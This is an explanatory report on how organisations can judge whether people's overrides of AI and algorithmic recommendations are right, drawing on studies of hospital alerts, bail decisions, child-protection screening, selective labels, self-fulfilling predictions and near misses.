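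The evidence also doesn't show that algorithms generally beat judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, point out that 62 judges is a small sample. They also discuss a randomised trial in Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), in which judges received recommendations from a different risk assessment tool in some cases but not in others. The judges followed about 70% of the recommendations, and their error rates with and without the tool did not differ significantly. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, mainly by imposing cash bail where it was not needed.

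### How hospitals use overrides to find faulty alerts

The studies of call workers and judges measure how good people's overrides are. Hospitals also use overrides to find faults in the software. Their record systems display alerts when, for example, a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another. Many of these alerts follow written rules that set out when they should appear, so an investigator can check whether an alert followed its rule. This is harder with a model that has learned from data, because it has no written rule for each recommendation.

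One approach starts with the alerts that people override most. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of data from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. About 1,500 different alerts could interrupt staff, and 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The team showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed and why people overrode it.

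For most of the alerts, the panel could suggest a reason straight away. One alert reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this check, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor started before the pharmacist had finished. Other alerts existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not simply switch them off.

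The panel did not recognise an alert that had surged in April 2023, mostly at one site. The alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. The team learned from interviews with clinicians that the alert had started as a tool for infection-control administrators, and that the hospital had later extended it to nurses and doctors. The hospital had also stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around the time of the surge. The nurses at the site, many of them new, thought that monitoring isolation was not their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting anyone. Al Wahsh and colleagues leave its long-term effect on staff and patients to future research.

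Counting overrides shows where to look, but finding out what was wrong took interviews. Written comments can sometimes provide the same information with less work. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, doctors and other staff could type a reason when they overrode an alert. The hospitals kept these comments for audits, until a student researcher happened to notice how angry some of them were. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then gathered 36,369 comments about 120 alert rules. They read up to 50 comments on each rule and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic.

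They found that 62 of the rules were broken, meaning the alert had appeared at least once when it should not have under its own rule. Another 13 rules worked as written but did not account for something important in the patient's record. Together, these made up 27% of the rules that produced an alert during the study.

One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that can be dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or nobody had tested it for 90 days. Staff commented that they had tested it and the level was normal. The alert was also appearing when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospitals corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

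Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol. The rule had left out carvedilol because the drug database listed it under a different class. One user responded to the alert with "You are stupid". A third alert recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests. The hospitals excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly.

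Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to examine first. Ranking the rules by how often people commented on them worked worse than chance. Of the top 20 rules, 8 had a problem, compared with about 12 expected in a random list. Ranking by angry words and punctuation in the comments put 16 problem rules in the top 20, and using a simple machine-learning classifier put 17 there. The classifier needed much more preparation, so the hospitals chose to look for angry words and punctuation instead. They began sending the team that maintains the alerts a daily email of all new comments, with the angry ones highlighted.

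Language models can now summarise comments that nobody has time to read. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two physicians and OpenAI's GPT-4 each summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five specialists rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which were GPT-4's. Its summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year of comments on every alert that had at least 20 would cost about $8.

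The physicians sometimes left out a reason or misread one. Several comments on an alert about preventing blood clots said that the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk around and so less in need of treatment. One physician thought the word described where the patient was. GPT-4 interpreted it correctly, but elsewhere it produced vague categories such as "specific medical circumstances". By contrast, one physician noted in a summary that an alert was checking the timing of a blood test incorrectly, which is much more useful to someone repairing the alert. The study did not test whether either kind of summary led to better alerts.

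A summary can't be more informative than the comments it is based on. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of the overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, the recorded reason was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Only 13,461 overrides came with free text, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

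The doctors probably stopped explaining their overrides because so many of the alerts were needless. A doctor who wanted to prescribe nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs. Duplicate warnings made up 80% of all alerts. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overridden alerts against the patients' records and judged that the doctors had been right to override 79% of them.

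The sample also contains a real case like that of the two offices. Doctors overrode 94.7% of the duplicate-drug alerts, and the pharmacists agreed with 32 of the 37 overrides they reviewed. Doctors overrode 49.3% of the alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, but the pharmacists agreed with only 16 of the 37 overrides they reviewed. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have worried about the duplicate-drug alerts, although the allergy overrides were more likely to be mistakes and could have caused severe reactions.

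People might give better reasons for overriding an alert if the menu offered better options. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that many of the reasons given were that the alert was inaccurate, and recommended that hospitals improve the options they offer. But even perfect reasons would not reveal an alert that failed to appear, because there is nothing to override. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that missing alerts were particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions often lasted a long time.

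### Why agreement is also ambiguous

When people accept a recommendation, they usually leave no comment. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, trusted the AI without checking, or clicked the wrong button.

The randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians mentioned earlier shows how misleading agreement with AI can be. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave each clinician nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a life-threatening breathing problem. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause. They saw two cases without AI as a baseline. Another six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one, according to Physician's Weekly. About half of the clinicians also saw images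 meant to explain each prediction.

The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points from the baseline with the standard model and its explanations, but fell 11.3 points with the biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did not prevent that fall, even though they showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

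In a hospital's records, a clinician who accepts a good prediction looks the same as one who accepts a biased prediction. If clinicians went along with a biased model, the override rate would be low, and managers might conclude that the model was reliable. Jabbour and colleagues could detect the problem because they had a correct diagnosis for each case.

People may also accept advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In Kentucky, only some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the decisions even when the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same. This may be because judges expect less blame for following a recommendation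 if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that where judges face competitive elections, those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra agreement with the algorithm had done little to make decisions more accurate. Allegheny County requires workers to get a supervisor's approval to depart from some scores, which could also increase agreement because it makes following the tool easier than overriding it.

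An override does not always mean that the person rejected the advice. In a trial at 15 primary-care clinics, an alert recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* that doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts, most often because they wanted to measure the patient's blood pressure again first. One doctor complained about an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Yet doctors who saw the alerts ordered the recommended treatment more often than doctors who did not (49.9% against 34.6%). Some had apparently dismissed the alert and then followed its advice later in the visit.

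Acceptance could be equally misleading. The alert came with an order for the recommended drug already ticked, and in four cases the doctor seems to have signed it by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a list of their current medications and wrote to the clinic that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order. If the patient had not read the list, the order would have stayed in the clinic's data as a case of the doctor agreeing with the alert.

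## How can an organisation find out whether the person or the AI was right?

The clinic discovered the mistaken losartan order only by luck. Usually an organisation knows what the AI recommended and what the person decided, but not the correct answer. The cases where it does learn the correct answer are often not typical of the rest.

### Selective labels

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) gives the example of police officers who find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband by searching that person, and so have no record of what everyone else was carrying. As with the jailed defendants in the bail study, this is a problem of selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the recorded outcomes that people use to train or test a model, and they are selective when earlier decisions determined which cases have a label.

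Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 expense claims for errors and flags 200. Staff check 150 of the flagged claims and find 60 errors, and they check 50 of the other 800 and find 5. Their manager wants to know what share of all the errors are in the flagged claims.

| | Flagged claims | Other claims | Share of errors that the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 800 | |
| Claims that staff checked | 150 | 50 | |
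| Errors that staff found | 60 | 5 | 92% (60 of 65) |
| Errors if the checked claims were a random sample of each group | 80 | 80 | 50% (80 of 160) |
| Errors in the worst case for the AI | 60 | 755 | 7% (60 of 815) |
| Errors in the best case for the AI | 110 | 5 | 96% (110 of 115) |

Judging by the records, the AI flagged 92% of the errors. But staff checked 75% of the flagged claims and only 6% of the others, so they were much more likely to find errors the AI had flagged than errors it had missed.

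If staff chose which claims to check at random within each group, the manager can correct for this. Staff found errors in 40% of the flagged claims they checked, which suggests that 80 of the 200 flagged claims contain errors. They found errors in 10% of the other claims they checked, which suggests that 80 of the 800 unflagged claims do too. On this estimate, the AI flagged only half of the claims with errors.

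If the manager does not know how staff chose which claims to check, the manager can be certain only of the limits. In the worst case for the AI, the 50 unchecked flagged claims contain no errors and all 750 of the other unchecked claims are wrong. In the best case, all 50 are wrong and none of the 750 are. The true share is therefore between about 7% and 96%.

The extremes are unlikely, and asking staff how they chose which claims to check would help narrow the range. If they picked unflagged claims that looked suspicious, the remaining 750 probably contain fewer errors than the sample suggests, which would mean the AI did better than 50%. If they picked short claims that were quick to check, the AI may have done worse.

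Missing outcomes can also make it hard to compare a person with an AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid it. But if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check, so the company couldn't tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

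According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't solve this problem. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree. This gives a model more to learn from, but the model would also learn any mistake the experts share.

### When the decision changes the outcome

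Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead. If a doctor treats a patient because of an AI warning and the patient stays well, the record will contain a warning and no illness, as it would after a false alarm.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because a model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments make a default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A forecast of heavy traffic can have the opposite effect if it leads drivers to avoid the road.

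This concern is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title, reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. Other scholars later showed that a forecast can in principle be accurate if the forecaster allows for its effect.

Retraining a model can have a similar result without anyone intending it. Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate, and for each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank adds enough interest to raise the actual default rate by a quarter of a point. A model trained on old loans predicts 20%, the bank raises its interest rates, and 25% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 25%, and 26.25% default. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual default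 rates both settle at about 26.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes of its own use leaves it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, repeated retraining may never produce a stable model. In the bank's case, if each point of predicted risk added more than a point to actual defaults, the predictions would climb towards 100%. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a newer result that many common ways of updating a model achieve a looser kind of stability however strongly the model affects the data, although this may take many deployments.

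A stable model can still be harmful. The bank's predicted default rate of 26.7% matches the actual rate, but a quarter of those defaults happen only because of the predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictions that influence outcomes can always be found that pass strict tests of accuracy, but that these predictions are not always desirable.

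To find the extra defaults, the bank would have to know how many people would default if it used no model. It could not learn this by comparing one version of the model with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues leaves out the case without a model, so it cannot be used to define the effect of introducing one.

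A medical model can harm patients and appear to become more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so it would have helped these patients most.

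The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| Model's accuracy score (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Following the model leads to 20 more deaths, but the AUC improves because these deaths are among patients for whom the model predicted poor outcomes. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was doing well.

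A model's score can also fall because the model is helping. If a hospital starts treating previously untreated high-risk patients, and the treatment works, fewer of them become ill and the predictions look worse. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed any outcomes.

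*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this in a simulation based on a published model that uses health records. The researchers assumed that the model's warnings led clinicians to treat a further share of patients, and that treatment prevented a share of the bad outcomes. As they raised both shares towards 100%, the model's measured accuracy fell significantly, although the model had not changed. A hospital that saw such a fall might abandon a model that was preventing harm.

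### Late outcomes and reviewers who have seen the answer

Some outcomes arrive too late to be of much use. A hospital that predicts six-month survival has to wait six months to check a prediction. If it updates its model every three months, it will always be checking a version it no longer uses.

Experts can review decisions sooner, but their review is not independent if they have seen the AI's answer. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and reviewers who see its answers accept 60 of those mistakes. If they make no other mistakes, they will find only 40 and estimate the AI's accuracy at 96% instead of 90%. They will also judge anyone who correctly overrode one of the other 60 to be wrong. The study of 457 clinicians described earlier, in which biased AI predictions made diagnoses less accurate, suggests that expertise does not fully protect reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes.

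### Training a model on decisions that it influenced

Developers sometimes train the next model on staff's decisions, treating them as the correct answers. Whether this helps depends on how good the decisions are. In the two hypothetical offices described earlier, the AI made 100 mistakes. Staff in Office A made 80, so their decisions would be slightly better training examples than the AI's own output. Staff in Office B made 160, so theirs would be worse. Training only on Office B's overrides would be worse still, because most of them were wrong.

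A model can also learn the wrong risk from accurate outcome data, because treatment changes the outcomes. Suppose 100 patients have the same pattern of test results, and 50 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The AI flags all 100, staff treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records could learn that the pattern carries a risk of only 10%, and stop flagging it. If staff then stop treating patients with this pattern, 50 of the next 100 will deteriorate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which a model's predictions affect the world that supplies the data for the next model.

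To avoid this, the developers need to know which patients staff treated because of a warning. But leaving those patients out of the training data would remove many of the patients most at risk.

*Medical machine learning operations*, a framework for using AI in radiology, warns that a model's performance can deteriorate if developers treat its own outputs as correct answers in training. Researchers call this model collapse, and its severity differs between models. For models that make diagnoses, the framework suggests having people label a small random sample of cases to check whether performance has dropped.

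There is little direct evidence of how much damage these loops do in working organisations. The study of post-market surveillance simulated the clinicians' treatments, and Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a real dataset but modelled how people would respond. These studies show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

### Designs that allow a fair comparison

An organisation can get better evidence by deciding in advance how it will collect it. The table compares five ways of doing this.

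| Design | What the organisation can find out | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit: staff check a random sample of cases, including ones the AI did not flag | How often the AI and the staff are wrong, and how many errors they miss | Takes staff time, and cannot reveal what would have happened after a different decision |
| Blinded second review: an expert judges the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first decision | Whether the AI or the first person was closer to an independent judgement | Takes expert time, and the expert may be wrong too |
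| Silent running: the AI makes predictions that staff do not see | How accurate the AI is on current cases when it cannot affect them | Delays any benefit, and does not show how staff would use the AI |
| Staggered introduction: departments start using the AI at different times, ideally in random order | How the whole change affects outcomes | Needs many departments, and other changes may happen at the same time |
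| Random assignment: software shows staff the recommendation in randomly chosen cases | How seeing the recommendation affects decisions and outcomes on average | Needs many cases, and some people miss a tool that might have helped them |

A random audit would answer the question about expense claims, but 50 unflagged claims are too few. If 5 errors turned up among 50 randomly chosen claims, the true error rate could be between roughly 4% and 21%. Even if the flagged claims contained exactly 80 errors, the AI's share of all errors could be between about 32% and 70%. If staff checked 200 unflagged claims and found 20 errors, that range would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%, so four times the work would cut the uncertainty by about half.

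A lender cannot learn from old files whether someone it turned down would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. A court could hardly do the same with defendants a judge considers dangerous. In radiology, *Medical machine learning operations* distinguishes diagnoses, which a person can check by labelling the scan again, from forecasts. If hospitals let a forecast replace proper follow-up, they lose the information that would show whether the forecast was right.

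Blinded reviewers usually work from the file, so they may know less than the person whose decision they are judging. A call worker might override a risk score because of something in the caller's voice, and a reviewer who reads only the notes could wrongly count the override as a mistake.

Before doctors rely on a model, silent running can reveal that conditions have changed since its developers tested it. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital that silently ran a preliminary system for predicting from chest X-rays which patients would deteriorate within 96 hours. Patients deteriorated after 10.1% of the 375 exams collected between 22 May and 24 June 2020, compared with 20.3% in the older data that the developers had used for testing.

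Staggered introduction suits changes that affect a whole department, such as new staffing rules, because a hospital cannot easily switch them on and off between patients. Random assignment is better for a recommendation on a screen. It shows whether people make better decisions overall when they see the recommendation, but not whether a particular override was right.

People may object to random assignment on ethical grounds because chance decides whether an algorithm plays a part in a decision about someone's child or freedom, often without that person's consent. An agency that believes a tool prevents harm may also find it hard to justify withholding it from half the people who might benefit.

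This objection is strongest when good evidence already shows that the tool helps or harms. Without such evidence, an agency that gives the tool to everyone also exposes people to an unknown effect, and makes that effect harder to measure. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. In the research he reviewed, people mostly could not do what the policies expected. Green argues that an agency should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions until it has evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and the public has reviewed and approved its case for using it.

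A randomised trial can provide some of that evidence while people continue to make every decision, but it cannot show whether using the AI is acceptable at all. Green argues that a government should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even if a person oversees it.

### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet to decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. They choose about 30%. The county gave them a tool similar to Allegheny County's, with scores based on the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services. The new allegation, which the team discusses in the meeting, does not affect it.

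The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Households were randomly assigned to a group whose scores the team could see or a group whose scores it could not, and a household stayed in its group if it was reported again. This mattered because each child was reported 2.2 times on average during the trial. In a trial at another agency, assignment depended on the day and the team, so a family with several reports was likely to get a score at some point.

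Grimon and Mills also had to deal with selective labels. Investigators mostly discover abuse in the families they visit, so the agency's own records would have contained little about abuse in other families. The researchers used hospital records from the whole state, which include injured children whether or not anyone had investigated their families. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries and for exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. They started counting visits 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can lead to a child seeing a doctor.

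Children whose teams could see the score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than the others (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county took into foster care had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those it did not. Injury admissions fell by 21%, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Cases in which a hospital explicitly recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect.

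Grimon and Mills specified the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them. They tried several other ways of combining them, which gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. Some children joined the trial so late that any harm had little time to appear in the records. Among children first reported in the trial's first year, the reduction was slightly larger, at 0.06 standard deviations.

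The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. A manager who measured only how often the teams followed high scores would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

But teams with the score did choose different children to investigate. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower than without the score. This result is also of borderline significance, but it suggests that teams had become better at recognising who did not need a visit. Investigators, who did not see the score themselves, found injuries in about 11% of investigated cases when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

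When teams had the score, they more often wrote in their notes about who had custody, what other children were in the family and how the situation had changed. Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those in which the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could think more about the new allegation. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. The score may also simply have reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

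The results on race are less certain. Teams were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the score, and about equally likely when they did, but only 170 of the children in the trial were Black. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error involving a statistics command.

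The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills used assumptions that favoured the algorithm to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When they assumed that investigations had realistic effects, the teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tool helped the teams than that the teams were better than the algorithm.

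### A trial with a bail judge

Kosuke Imai, a statistician and political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues ran the trial mentioned earlier, in which recommendations did not make bail decisions significantly more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The data cover 1,891 first arrests. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a risk assessment and a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signed promise or to require cash bail.

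Records show a judge's mistake when a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, but not when the judge required bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows how to compare the judge's decisions with and without the AI's recommendation even though the second kind of mistake is missing from the records.

Suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. With it, the judge releases 760, of whom 605 behave well and 155 do not. Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have behaved well if released. But because assignment was random, the total number who would behave well should be about the same in both groups. The judge released 5 more of them with the recommendation, so about 5 fewer faced unnecessary bail.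 There were also 5 more bad releases, so the total number of mistakes is about the same.

This only works if the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour through the judge's decision alone. If a judge told defendants that an algorithm had rated them as dangerous and this changed how they behaved, the comparison would no longer be fair.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. Only the cases where they disagree affect the difference between them, because when they agree they are either both right or both wrong. In the 943 cases without a recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm would have required bail. Their behaviour is on record, so the researchers know who was right. In another 89 cases, the judge required bail and the algorithm would have released the defendant. The researchers can't observe how these defendants would have behaved if released,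 so the algorithm could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the 89 cases.

The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the difference, which they narrowed by using data from both halves of the trial. The range was narrow enough to support the finding that using the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary bail.

Whether the judge did better overall depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who failed to appear. For violent crime, it favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. Below these values, the evidence did not clearly favour either.

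The study used interim data from one county, and according to Grimon and Mills it evaluated only one judge. It also scored each decision by what the defendant would have done if released, without accounting for whether bail would have prevented that behaviour. Still, the small effect is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

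An organisation can use the same data to test other algorithms without running another trial, as long as the records contain the information they need. The researchers gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. It too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge. A court considering a newer model could run it on the same cases before letting a judge see its advice.

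## Why do near misses so often teach nothing?

A near miss is a single event, whereas a trial compares hundreds or thousands of cases. Because nobody was hurt, there is also less pressure to investigate. One patient was about to go home because of a wrong AI score when a senior colleague spotted the bleed. The hospital can treat this as proof that its safeguards work, or as a warning that the tool and the radiologist both missed a bleed and the patient avoided brain damage only because one colleague caught it. The facts support both interpretations, but only the warning gives anyone a reason to change something.

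In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it as a sign of strength and "vulnerable" when they take it as a sign of weakness. Investors seem to prefer the first reading. In a study cited in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), investors valued shares more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when there had been no attack.

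### Experiments on lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly. A manager who was only lucky would therefore face few questions about the decision.

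In a second set of experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from associating the situation with a good result, while the estimate comes from applying rules.

Later experiments, with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University, used floods and hurricanes. In one, about 100 participants decided how much flood insurance to buy, according to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011). One group had no prior near misses, another had one, and another had three seasons of them. People who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance, and some bought none, even though the information they had suggested a high risk. They were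 also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. Experts in risk and natural disasters showed the same pattern as the general public, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

The way a near miss is described affects the risks people take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur with near misses they saw as disasters that almost happened. The first kind led to riskier choices about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The second kind counteracted this effect. But according to *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, the second kind only restores the caution people would have had without a near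 miss.

These experiments mostly asked people to make hypothetical choices. Tinsley and colleagues also limit the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, which leaves out last-minute rescues. So the experiments do not directly test how people react when a colleague catches an AI's mistake. The reassuring reading may be even more tempting in that case, because the colleague did do well, but this is an inference.

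Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational. Suppose a manager thinks a check is equally likely to miss 10% or 50% of an AI system's errors, an average of 30%. When the check catches an error, the manager should lower that estimate to about 24%, because a good check is more likely to catch one. But the error is also evidence about how often the AI makes mistakes. If the manager had expected one such error in 10,000 documents and now thinks one in 1,000 is more realistic, the expected number of errors that get past the check rises from 0.3 to 2.4 per 10,000 documents. A manager who updates only the estimate of the check's miss rate will feel safer even though the risk is eight times higher than expected.

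Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US commercial airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. The airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but near misses led to changes only when they showed obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If even they overlook near misses that seem harmless, an office that has just started using AI will probably overlook more.

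### Learning from very few events

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisational scholars James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined how organisations learn when the events they need to learn from have happened only once, or never. One way is to record more details of a single event and ask people with different interests to interpret it. Another is to study events that almost happened, or imagine ones that could have. For example, an airline has very few collisions to study but many occasions when two aircraft came too close.

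March, Sproull and Tamuz noticed the same ambiguity as Dillon and Tinsley. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence of both danger and safety. They also distinguished between lessons that people share and lessons that are correct. The police officers in Heber City could all agree that the frog story shows the importance of proofreading. That would make the lesson easy to pass on, but it might still be wrong if the main problem was a backlog that left no time to proofread.

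One near miss proves that a certain failure can happen but gives very little evidence of how often. Even a run of successful catches is weaker evidence of a reliable check than it seems. Suppose staff caught all ten of the AI errors that occurred in a year. A check that misses one error in ten would have a 35% chance of doing the same. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the department may know about those ten errors only because somebody caught them.

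### How deviations come to seem normal

Repeated near misses give an organisation more evidence, but it may use that evidence to justify carrying on. The best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. According to Vice's *How mistakes were made*, a presidential commission later found that NASA managers had known as early as 1977 that the seals performed poorly at low temperatures. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches, but the damage had never been bad enough to cause a catastrophe, and NASA did not redesign the seals.

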